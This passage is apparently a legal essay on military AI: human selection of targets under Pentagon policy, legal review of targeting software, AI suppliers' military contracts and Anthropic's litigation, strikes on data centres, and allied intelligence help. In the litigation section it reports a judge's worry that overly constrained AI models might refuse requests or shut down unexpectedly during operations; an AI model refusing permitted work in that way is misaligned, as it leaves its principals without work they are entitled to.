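A semi-autonomous weapon needs no such review. Its software may find, identify and rank potential targets, point them out to the operator and determine when to fire, as long as the operator selects the targets. Which procedure applies therefore depends on whether a human selects the targets. The directive does not set a minimum time for that selection or specify what information the operator must have.

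The directive mostly doesn't cover targeting software that isn't part of a weapon. So a drone that can pick out one radar and attack it may need approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials, while a program that nominates a thousand targets for human approval doesn't need such senior approval under this policy. That difference is hard to justify by the number of people each could endanger.

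Bondar and Mande propose that the update the president ordered in June 2026 cover the software that commands weapons, which would close part of this gap. A rule about the quality of human selection would close more of it, because even under a broad definition of autonomy, a force could meet the requirement with a reviewer who approves everything.

### Whether decision support needs a legal review

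Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" they develop or acquire and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not bind the United States, but Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review weapons before the department acquires them.

The case for including decision support in Article 36 reviews begins with the words "means or method", which would add nothing if the drafters had meant only weapons. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* counts the systems associated with cyber weapons among the means of cyber warfare, and by analogy software that directs bombs could be a means too. A way of choosing targets could also count as a method. Klonowska argued for reviewing some decision support in a 2020 article on the rule. Such reviews would also serve the rule's purpose, since a state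 that discovers before a war that its software cannot tell police officers from fighters can correct it before anyone dies.

One argument against requiring a legal review of AI decision support is that maps, radios and spreadsheets also help an army choose targets, and nobody thinks each of those needs a review. Decision support injures no one directly, and whether its use is lawful depends largely on the people who receive the output. Developers may also update the software every week, while lawyers designed review procedures for equipment that stays the same for years.

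These objections justify limiting the duty to review, but not exempting all decision support from it. A workable rule would cover software that proposes particular people or objects for attack, or that estimates the civilian harm an attack would cause. It would not cover maps or repair forecasts. The software would need a new review after any change that could alter who becomes a target, such as a lower threshold or a wider definition of an operative, but not after every correction to the display.

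The reviewers would have to examine the software together with the checks the force intends to use. A system with a 10 percent error rate might pass if analysts with independent sources spend half an hour on each nomination, but fail if they have 20 seconds.

### How suppliers moved towards the same line

Technology companies have increasingly used human approval to decide what they will sell. When Google's part in Project Maven became public in March 2018, the company said that its technology "flags images for human review" and was for non-offensive uses only. Thousands of employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war. They did not accept that human review separated their work from any strikes that followed.

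Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. In February 2025 it removed that limit on what it would build. In the revised principles, it instead promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

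OpenAI made a similar change. Until January 2024 its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. In February 2026 it agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks and published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The contract names Directive 3000.09, which permits some autonomous weapons, so this restriction depends on a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. However, OpenAI also says that it will not let its models direct such weapons.

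OpenAI has more practical control than a written promise would give it, because it runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software and has cleared employees working with the government. This may help the company notice misuse, but it also brings civilian engineers closer to live operations. An OpenAI employee who fixes a fault so that a raid can proceed that night would be in the same position as the headquarters engineer, regardless of what the contract calls the product.

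Google's agreement for classified work reportedly also permits any lawful government purpose. The Information reported in April 2026 that the agreement states that Google's AI is not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and gives Google no veto over lawful military decisions. Some suppliers also limit uses other than weapons, as Microsoft did when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit over surveillance.

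Anthropic refused similar terms, but its own limit was close to the one the others accepted. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 to use Claude "for all lawful uses", Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

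Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in a January 9 memorandum that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. The company thus did not object in principle to intelligence or planning work for strikes that a human would approve.

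Fox News reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this issue, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about what the Pentagon should do now than about who could rule out such weapons in future. Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on February 24 that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power".

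A contractual limit is also hard to police. The court found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its policy on the Pentagon or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The version for national security users recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see them. It would therefore have struggled to find out whether an officer spent 20 seconds or 30 minutes reviewing a target that Claude had helped to rank.

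Shoker and Dorsey call such red lines a "remarkably low bar". They argue that by focusing on fully autonomous weapons, companies draw attention away from the systems they already help to build, which select, rank and validate targets. That criticism is fair with regard to civilians near a target, because a rule against removing the human does not improve the human's review. Amodei's concern about reliability also applies to decision support, since a model too unreliable to choose a target alone may also mislead the officer who relies on it. The limit still has some value because it keeps a person in a position to refuse, which matters if the force gives that person time and information.

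### The litigation over Anthropic's refusal

Hegseth responded to the refusal by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and exceeded its authority under the law Hegseth relied on. The government's full justification was a four-page memorandum, and the government had backed away from its central claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models.

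The judgment set aside that designation and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. It also blocked President Trump's instruction that all federal agencies stop using the company's products. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The government's appeal of her earlier, preliminary order was still before the Ninth Circuit in October.

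The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation on September 25. It held two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting, that the Pentagon had acted reasonably (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. The California finding that Anthropic could not access deployed models answers only part of this concern, since a model can also refuse a request because of how its developer trained it.

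According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The judges would decide whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier that insists on such a limit, not whether an officer's approval of an AI recommendation satisfies the duty to verify a target.

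## Data centres: when computing becomes a lawful target

The software that an officer consults before approving a strike runs on servers, often in a commercial data centre that also serves banks, shops and hospitals. The enemy may attack that building only if it is a military objective, no matter who approved the strike or who works inside. Lawyers have applied that test to factories, bridges and power stations for decades, but Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026 raised the question of how it applies to cloud computing.

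### The two-part test

An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* describes this definition as universally accepted customary law, so it also binds states that never ratified Additional Protocol I.

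A commercial data centre has no inherent military character and is rarely in a militarily important location. Its status therefore usually depends on its current use or its purpose, meaning the use the enemy intends for it. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply the test to several kinds of computing in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Servers that store and process military intelligence, or run AI for military operations, plainly contribute to military action, and destroying them would usually disrupt those operations. A server that holds only the personnel records of civilian employees with no military role, such as park rangers, makes no such contribution.

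Having trained a model that the military uses is not enough to make a data centre a lawful target. The Intercept cites an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana, whose 500,000 chips helped to build Claude. Bombing it would not remove Claude from the military systems that already run it. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a law scholar at Harvard, told The Intercept that the site could become a target if it were currently training the model for use in military operations, for instance by fine-tuning how the model classifies objects.

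Lawyers disagree about how close the contribution must be to the fighting. The American manual does not require it to be direct or proximate. In its 2024 report on challenges to IHL, the ICRC requires a "close connection" between the object's use and the fighting, as when a power station supplies a military headquarters. This difference matters most for logistics. A server used to route shells to batteries in combat meets the first condition on either reading. One that forecasts next year's demand for tyres might meet it on the American reading but probably not on the ICRC's. Even if it did, the attacker would have to show what definite advantage it expected from disrupting tyre orders.

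### Why the building may be a target when its engineer is not

A civilian loses protection only by taking a *direct* part in hostilities, while an object needs only to make an *effective* contribution to military action. The same work can therefore help make a data centre a lawful target while the civilians who do it remain protected. The ICRC's stricter reading narrows this gap but does not close it, because the ICRC accepts that some attacks on infrastructure may aim to reduce the production of war matériel, while Melzer considers the civilians who produce it protected.

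There is good reason to treat a server differently from the person who maintains it. An attacker who destroys the server has already gained most of the military benefit, and does not need a right to attack the person too.

| What the server does | Is it a military objective? | Is the civilian who runs it a lawful target, on Melzer's reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Stores military intelligence | Usually | No |
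| Runs the detector during a campaign | Yes | Only while working for a particular operation |
| Trained the detector last year | No, unless it has a new military use | No |
| Holds park rangers' personnel records | No | No |
| Tracks munitions and aircraft | Usually | Only while assigning them to a particular operation |

The logistics contractor fits the last row. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US military academy at West Point, lists AI-assisted logistics among the uses that can make a data centre a target. The building that houses his program may remain a lawful target even while he is only counting tyres and the enemy is not allowed to target him.

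If a technician who is not taking part in hostilities is inside a data centre, the attacker must count his expected death as civilian harm. Suppose 30 such technicians work there by day and four at night. If a night attack is feasible and offers the same advantage, the attacker must choose the night. In July 2026 Ukrainian drones struck two warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries, killing eight employees. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the warehouses supplied components for drones. According to Just Security, if Zelensky was right, the presence of the night shift did not make the warehouses immune from attack, but attacking in the early morning, when fewer people were there, may have been a proper precaution.

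### Iran's attacks on Amazon

Before sunrise on March 1, 2026, Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site. The strikes caused fires and cut power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage.

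All three sites went offline. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking and payments were among the services that failed, and *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) adds food delivery, transport and logistics networks. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

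Iran attacked again on April 1, the day after the IRGC published its list of eighteen companies, striking an AWS facility in Bahrain. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) reports that the IRGC also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. In July the IRGC claimed to have destroyed the central infrastructure of Amazon's Bahrain data centre. AWS's public status page did not confirm this, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

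Iran and its opponents both attacked data centres. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on March 5.

Iranian state television said the March strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's "military and intelligence activities". No public evidence shows whether they had one. RUSI notes that AWS hosts Maven, but that does not establish which buildings it runs in. American rules require cloud contractors to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official authorises an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore doubt that American forces stored their most sensitive data in these buildings. If the buildings had any military use, they think it was more likely to be running AI, because nearby servers respond faster. The armed forces of the UAE, Bahrain or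 Israel might also have used the sites.

### Why an army cannot attack to find out

If Iran attacked the data centres to find out what they did, it broke the law regardless of what it learned. An attacker must verify a target before the attack and must already have good grounds to regard it as a military objective. The attack may reveal the building's function, for example if an American system fails soon afterwards, but evidence gained that way does not satisfy the duty to verify beforehand.

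Klonowska and Schmitt think it more likely that Iran struck because it suspected military use. That raises the question of how much doubt the law tolerates, since attackers are rarely completely certain. Klonowska and Schmitt would weigh the value of the expected effect, the chance of achieving it, the degree of uncertainty and the civilian harm if the attacker is wrong. The prevailing view is that where doubt remains, objects, like people, are presumed civilian.

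Suppose an army knows that a company runs the enemy's targeting software in one of its 30 regional data centres, but not which one. Without further information, each building has about a 3 percent chance of being the right one. Destroying all 30 would certainly stop the software, but it would also destroy 29 civilian buildings. The law requires a separate judgement about each building, and the ICRC rejects classifying an adversary's whole communications network as a military objective. On March 11 the Iranian news agency Tasnim came close to such a classification when it listed dozens of regional facilities as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure".

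A contract with the military can provide better evidence, but lawyers disagree about how much weight it should carry. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that Amazon's relationship with the Pentagon does not matter by itself, because the particular building must serve the military or be certain to do so in future. Alcala and Nasu give more weight to purpose. They argue that a contract for the military use of equipment can be enough to show what the enemy intends, and that servers with suitable capabilities could qualify as lawful targets before the military uses them.

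The argument from contracts is sound when the contract identifies the equipment. It is much weaker for a company-wide agreement. The Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, for example, does not show that a given data hall in Dubai will ever run a military program. Capability is even weaker evidence, because the chips that run a targeting model can also run a chatbot. A test based on capability would expose most large AI data centres to attack, and Just Security expressly excludes the mere capacity for conversion to military use.

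Iran probably lacked good evidence of any kind. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used the sites, and suggests that it may have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, affect or learn about military systems, and disrupt ordinary life. The Conversation (2026) suggests more simply that the buildings were convenient targets because they were large, fragile and undefended. Economic damage and public alarm are not military advantages, so they cannot make a civilian building a military objective, although they would not make an attack on a real military objective unlawful.

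Retaliation cannot justify the attacks either. The IRGC presented its April attacks as a response to killings of Iranians, and its July attack as a response to American strikes on a nuclear plant under construction. Customary law may leave some room for reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to force an enemy to stop its own violations. However, reprisals require a prior demand and warning, and they may be directed only at the state responsible for the violations. Just Security therefore rejects the idea that Iran could answer American violations by attacking a desalination plant in Kuwait. The case for attacking an American-owned data centre in Bahrain is hardly stronger, since much of the harm falls on people in Bahrain.

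Moffet and Travers conclude that Iran's strikes were probably war crimes. The published evidence that the strikes were unlawful is stronger than the evidence of individual guilt, which would depend on what particular commanders knew. Iran has produced no solid intelligence that the buildings served its enemies' forces, and its broadcaster's explanation suggests that it had none.

### When an army shares the building

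Suppose a data centre has 1,000 servers, and the army runs the detector on 50 of them. A drone cannot hit only those 50, and a fire would probably spread to the rest. Under international law, the building is either a military objective or a civilian object. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin point out that the law does not recognise "dual-use" as a category, though people often use the term for such buildings. On the prevailing view, the building's military use makes the whole building a military objective. If a campus has several separate buildings, each must qualify by itself.

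The main dispute is over the other 950 servers. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible military objective when they assess whether civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC does count this damage, and holds that an attacker must also consider feasible ways of sparing the civilian servers, such as a cyber operation that cuts off the army's access or a strike on only one part of the building.

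| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians die in the building | Counts | Counts |
| The attack destroys the 950 civilian servers | Does not count | Counts |
| Patients die because a hospital loses its systems | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Customers cannot open a banking app for a day | Does not count | Does not count |

A long banking failure could count as civilian harm if it had physical consequences such as severe hunger. The law is unsettled on whether a loss of function without such consequences ever counts. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an object whose destruction counts as civilian damage, which matters to the AWS customers who kept their only copy of their data in the zone that Amazon could not restore.

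The ICRC's view is better for data centres. On the American view, an army that rents 50 servers removes the other 950 from the calculation, even though their owners may not know the army is there. Defenders of that view can reply that the ICRC's approach rewards armies for hiding among civilians, but it does not make the building immune. If destroying the detector would save a brigade from imminent attack, the advantage may well outweigh the loss of 950 servers.

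If a backup site takes over within seconds, an attacker may gain almost nothing by striking a data centre. Alcala and Nasu think the building might then fail the test for a military objective. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, argues that the assessment of military advantage must ignore backups. Klonowska and Schmitt take a middle position. They think the advantage is still definite but so small that it can justify little civilian harm.

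Their position works well if the civilian servers count. On the American view it offers much less protection, because a night attack that kills nobody and causes no foreseeable harm outside the data centre might be allowed even if it brings very little military advantage. Alcala and Nasu's approach avoids this result and fits the requirement to judge advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", since a working backup is one of those circumstances. An attacker who plans to destroy the backup as well could still show an advantage from the two attacks together.

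Moffet and Travers go further, arguing that attacks on data centres are generally prohibited. In their view, a strike on a shared building might be unlawful even if the military really uses it, because bombs and drones cannot single out the military servers. This is too broad as a general rule, since an attack on a building that is itself a military objective has a specific target. Their argument is much stronger where the building also supports hospitals or water supplies, because the foreseeable harm may then be excessive on either view. SMEX, a digital-rights group, holds that data centres should not be lawful targets at all, but it also wants governments and operators to take precautions to keep data centres from becoming targets.

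### Whether military and civilian computing can be separated

The law also requires the side that might be attacked to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible, for instance by keeping military objectives away from them. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that armed forces could avoid data centres that serve civilians, put military servers in separate buildings or portable units, or at least stay out of buildings that support critical services such as health and banking.

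Military and civilian computing can technically be separated. South Korea built a data centre for its armed forces, and North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. The Intercept reports that Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, served by data centres in Iowa and Virginia. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modular data centres that forces can take with them.

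Commercial clouds are useful largely because they are shared. A provider can move work to whichever site has spare capacity, and an army can draw on far more advanced chips than it could buy. Israel has defended its use of commercial clouds on such grounds. The duty to separate extends only to what is feasible, so an army could argue that it has no practical alternative. That argument is more persuasive for a sudden need during a battle than for years of routine storage.

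A building's legal status can also change when software moves between sites. If the detector runs in one data centre in the morning and another in the afternoon, the first becomes civilian again unless the attacker has good reason to expect the software to return. An enemy can hardly track these changes from outside, and providers may struggle to as well. The Intercept has reported that Google executives worried they would be unable to tell how Israel's military was using their cloud.

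Buzatu recommends strict compartments within shared systems where full separation is impossible. Separate accounts and encryption can help confine a cyber operation to military data, but only physical distance protects civilian servers from a drone strike on the military ones.

Even placing military data centres far from civilian ones protects the civilian sites less if an enemy cannot tell them apart. Amazon does not publish the locations of its Pentagon-only data centres, since any country at war with the United States would have reason to attack them. An enemy that knows the Pentagon uses Amazon, but not where, may continue to suspect the civilian sites. Amazon could publish a list of sites with no military work, but it would have to keep military programs out of them even when capacity ran short, and a single false entry would give the enemy a reason to doubt the rest.

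## Assistance from outside: allied states and technology companies

An army's targeting software may run on servers in a country that is not at war, use an ally's satellite images and depend on a company based in yet another country. The rules on direct participation in hostilities can determine whether the enemy may attack a particular civilian providing this help, but not whether the ally has joined the war or whether the company's managers share responsibility for a crime.

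### Three questions about a state that helps

A state that helps another to fight faces three separate legal questions:

- Has it become a party to the armed conflict?
- Has it used force in breach of the United Nations Charter?
- Has it assisted a wrongful act by the state it is helping?

Under IHL, a party to a conflict has duties and its soldiers are lawful targets. *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law* (Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne, 2024) stresses that becoming a party is not in itself illegal. It also gives the enemy no right to attack, because the UN Charter still applies. If a state joins a war to defend the victim of aggression at the victim's request, the aggressor has no right of self-defence against that state. So if American support made the United States a party to the war on Ukraine's side, a Russian missile aimed at American officers in Germany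 would still violate the Charter, even though IHL would treat those officers as lawful targets.

The third question falls under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. A state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. The commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act, but lawyers disagree about whether knowledge alone should be enough.

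A state does not become a party to a war just by breaching Article 16 or the law of neutrality, which traditionally forbids states outside a war to help either side. During the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, Kuwait reportedly let Iraqi combat aircraft use its airspace and gave Iraq money and logistical help. Iran called Kuwait a party to the war, but other states did not. Wentker and colleagues argue that neutrality law exists to contain wars, so it would defeat its own purpose if every breach brought another state into the war.

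### When a helper becomes a party

No treaty explains how a state joins a war that others have started. The ICRC has proposed a "support-based approach" for states that intervene in a conflict involving an armed group. The outside state becomes a party if four conditions are met:

1. A conflict of this kind already exists on the territory where the state intervenes.
2. The state's actions relate to the conduct of hostilities in that conflict.
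3. Those actions support one of the parties.
4. The state has officially decided to give that support.

An outside state can become a party to an existing conflict even if its own contribution would not be violent enough to start a new one. Otherwise, states could divide the work of a bombing campaign so that some of them never became parties to the conflict.

Wentker and colleagues offer a general test for when a helper becomes a party to a conflict, including a war between states. The helper's acts must be directly connected to hostilities, and it must cooperate or coordinate with another party on those hostilities. It must also know the relevant facts, such as how its partner is using the help. It need not want to be a party or regard itself as one, and the enemy's opinion does not decide its status.

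This test resembles Melzer's "integral part" rule and gives similar results. A state does not become a party to the conflict by providing money, general weapons supplies or general combat training, but it can by helping to decide on specific operations. Sharing routine intelligence does not make it a party, even if the intelligence is militarily useful. Sharing intelligence on a specific target may, because locating and verifying a target are steps in an operation against it.

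Other writers set the threshold for becoming a party to a war much lower or much higher. Opinio Juris' *U.S. and Allied Involvement in the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2022) argues that any significant operational, logistical or intelligence support makes a state a party, and that Ukraine's main supporters had therefore already entered the war. It urges them to acknowledge this and increase their help. *Co-belligerency*, from the French military research institute IRSEM, holds that financing, arming, training or giving intelligence to another state's forces does not make a state a party.

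"Significant" is a matter of degree, so the broader rule has the same weakness as Schmitt's criticality test for civilians: a hostile government can claim that a supporter is a party whenever it wants to. The narrower rule treats a yearly estimate of Russian tank production the same as the coordinates of a tank that Ukraine will hit in ten minutes. Wentker's test is better because it separates these cases, but it is imprecise. He concedes in *Party Status to Armed Conflict in International Law*, a reply to commentators on his book of that name, that the law's answer on how close the connection must be remains "approximate".

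### What the Nicaragua judgment decided

The leading judgment on arming one side in a foreign war is the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling on US support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In the 1980s the United States financed, armed and trained them, and gave them intelligence on government troops. The court held that arming and training the contras was an unlawful use of force against Nicaragua, and that funding them was unlawful intervention but not a use of force. The judgment concerns the use of force and did not set a test for when support makes a state a party to a conflict.

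The United States had argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels allegedly received Nicaraguan weapons. The court ruled that supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support is not an "armed attack", the condition for using force in self-defence. A state can therefore use force unlawfully by arming rebels without giving the victim a right to respond with force. Judge Robert Jennings thought this unrealistic. He agreed that supplying arms alone is not an armed attack, but argued that it could be an important part of one when combined with other involvement.

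The court also refused to hold the United States responsible for the contras' own violations of IHL. It held that financing the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations was not enough without effective control over the operations in which the violations took place. By this reasoning, a government that selects targets for another force is not automatically responsible for everything that force does.

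The kind of help matters to the questions about party status and force, as the table shows.

| Help | Party to the conflict, on Wentker's test? | Use of force against the enemy? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No | No |
| Weapons and training | Not if general | Yes for arming and training rebels; less settled for a state's army |
| General intelligence | No | Unsettled |
| Coordinates for a particular strike | Probably, if the two states coordinate | Arguable |
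| Refuelling bombers on a combat mission | Probably | Arguable |

If the helper does use force, collective self-defence may make that force lawful. Article 16 is not in the table because responsibility under it depends on whether the assisted act is wrongful and what the helper knows, not on the kind of help.

### Refuelling over Yemen

From 2015 until November 2018, American tanker aircraft refuelled planes of the Saudi-led coalition that was bombing the Houthi movement in Yemen. The American crews dropped no bombs, but the fuel let coalition crews spend longer in the air looking for targets.

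This help appears to satisfy all four of the ICRC's conditions. The Yemeni government was already fighting the Houthis, the coalition supported the government, and Washington had officially decided to support the coalition. The remaining condition is that the help relate to hostilities. Wentker and colleagues think that refuelling transport planes between bases would not be enough, but that refuelling combat aircraft as part of specific operations could be. This resembles the distinction between the ammunition driver's trip to the port and his trip to the guns.

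Reuters reported in October 2016 that US government lawyers had discussed whether American support for the coalition made the United States a party to the war in Yemen, but had not reached a conclusion. That month, coalition aircraft bombed a funeral in Sanaa, killing at least 140 people.

Responsibility for such an attack is harder to establish than party status. General Joseph Votel, then the head of US Central Command, told senators in March 2018 that his command did not track the purpose of the missions it refuelled. The United States knew that it was fuelling a bombing campaign, but Article 16 requires knowledge of the circumstances of the wrongful act. Defenders of the American position could say that nobody in the tanker knew where the bombs would fall. That defence weakened as reports of unlawful strikes accumulated, because a government that keeps helping without asking where the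 aircraft are going is choosing not to know. The law does not settle when deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge.

### Coordinates from Wiesbaden

In February 2022 the United States sent more than 300 people from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps to Wiesbaden in Germany. With partners from other countries, they set up a centre to combine intelligence for Ukraine. The fullest public account of its work is Adam Entous's investigation for The New York Times, published in March 2025. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study, relies on Entous for many of the details, so the two accounts are not independent.

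The United States at first withheld targeting data that would help Ukraine retake Crimea and the parts of the Donbas that Russia had held since 2014, but lifted that restriction in April. It also refused to help Ukraine attack Russian territory or locate Russia's most senior commanders.

In May 2022 the operational group at Wiesbaden, Task Force Dragon, began sending Ukraine coordinates and a priority level for each Russian position over a secure link, without revealing how it had found them. Officials avoided the word "target", calling positions on the ground "points of interest" and airborne threats "tracks of interest". The first one the task force sent was a single stationary object, and soon it was supplying several during one battle. It also reviewed Ukraine's target lists for the American HIMARS rocket launcher, advised where to place the launchers and suggested when to fire.

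The limits on assistance continued to loosen. By October 2022 the US Navy could give Ukraine points of interest for Russian ships beyond Crimea's territorial waters. During Ukraine's later campaign against Crimea, American and British officers oversaw nearly every aspect of each strike, including the missiles' flight paths. In September 2024 the CIA helped Ukraine attack an ammunition depot at Toropets, inside Russia. Its officers described the depot's weak points and the air defences along the way, calculated how many drones Ukraine needed and charted their routes.

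In April 2022, American officers identified the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, during a routine call with Ukrainian officers. The Ukrainians then sank the ship without having told the Americans that they planned to attack it. American officials were alarmed. The information concerned a specific target, but on this account the United States was not knowingly coordinating a strike, so under Wentker's test the call alone probably did not make it a party to the conflict.

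American officers reportedly knew the target and purpose of the Toropets attack and helped to plan it. If so, both parts of Wentker's test seem to be met. The regular supply of coordinates from May 2022 probably met them too, since Task Force Dragon knew that Ukraine would fire at the positions. Jones quotes a European intelligence chief as saying that NATO officials "are part of the kill chain now."

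### Whether "points of interest" changed anything

Ukraine received the same coordinates and priority level under either name, and party status depends on the facts. A civilian contractor at Wiesbaden who sent a "point of interest" to a battery waiting to fire would be taking a direct part in hostilities, just as the contract analyst did when he sent the launcher's coordinates.

American officials could reply that the phrase described a real division of labour, in which they supplied information and Ukraine decided what to attack. The Pentagon insisted on this after reports that its intelligence had helped Ukraine kill Russian generals. A supplier that has no part in the decision is less involved than one that helps make it, but its work is still part of the operation. The task force also came close to making decisions itself when it reviewed target lists and suggested when to fire.

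Jones sees the terms as a form of plausible deniability. Through them, Washington also showed Russia that it wanted to limit its role, and reminded American staff that the decision to shoot was not theirs. Those effects may have been valuable in a confrontation between nuclear powers, but they were political and practical. Much the same is true of the ban on helping with strikes inside Russia. It may have reduced the risk of escalation, but an attack on Russian troops in the Donbas is as much a part of hostilities as an attack on a depot near Moscow.

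In March 2025 the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that the government had also suspended Ukraine's access to an American imagery service. But in October The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States would supply intelligence for long-range strikes on Russian energy sites.

If the United States was a party to the conflict before it paused intelligence sharing, the week-long pause probably did not change that. Wentker and colleagues accept that a state can leave a conflict by returning to general support, but they want evidence of a lasting change, so that states do not move in and out of a war every few days. An individual civilian can regain protection from attack sooner, within the hour on Melzer's reading.

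The same standards apply to states that Washington opposes. UNITED24 Media's *Germany Says Russia Is Helping Iran Identify Strike Targets* quotes Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, as saying during the war with Iran that Russia was "supporting Iran with information about potential targets". He gave no technical details. If Russia coordinated with Iran and sent it coordinates for particular strikes on American bases, it came as close to being a party to the war as the United States had in Ukraine. Whether Russia's help was a lawful use of force is a separate question, which depends on who had the right of self-defence.

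### Software from abroad

Ukraine has relied on both its own targeting software, such as Delta, and foreign products. Palantir supplies software that analyses satellite images, drone footage and reports from the ground and presents commanders with options. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has said the company is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Karp has a commercial interest in that estimate, and it does not show how much Palantir's employees contributed to any strike.

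For states, Wentker distinguishes between supplying an AI system and operating one. If a state gives decision support software to another army, which uses it to find targets, the transfer is like supplying any other military equipment and does not make the assisting state a party to the conflict. If the assisting state keeps operating the system during specific operations and passes on the target data, this is ordinary intelligence sharing, whether a person or a program found the target.

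The distinction works for software that an army installs and runs itself. It is harder to apply when the supplier hosts the program, watches for faults and changes the model every week. Suppose an allied government runs the detector on its own servers, and Ukrainian officers receive the alerts automatically without any allied official looking at them. The ally still operates the system, and Wentker holds that what a state's armed forces do through AI counts as the state's own conduct even where no human takes part in the particular incident. But if nobody in the allied government knows about a given strike, it is hard to say that the ally coordinated it. Wentker suggests that the law may have to give more weight to the earlier decision to deploy such a system, but is unsure how much that decision can settle.

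A private company's work does not automatically count as its home state's conduct. If a Palantir engineer in Kyiv repairs a program for a raid that night under a contract with Ukraine, the engineer may be taking a direct part in hostilities while the United States remains outside the war. If the Pentagon had hired the company and directed the work, the work would count as US conduct, because a state is responsible for private people who act on its instructions.

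### When a supplier shares in a crime

Company managers face more risk from criminal law than from the rules on party status. Under customary international law, people who aid and abet a war crime are guilty if their help has a substantial effect on the crime and they know that it assists the crime. This holds even if they did not want the crime to happen and it could have happened without them. But somebody must have committed a crime, so supplying the means for a lawful attack is not complicity.

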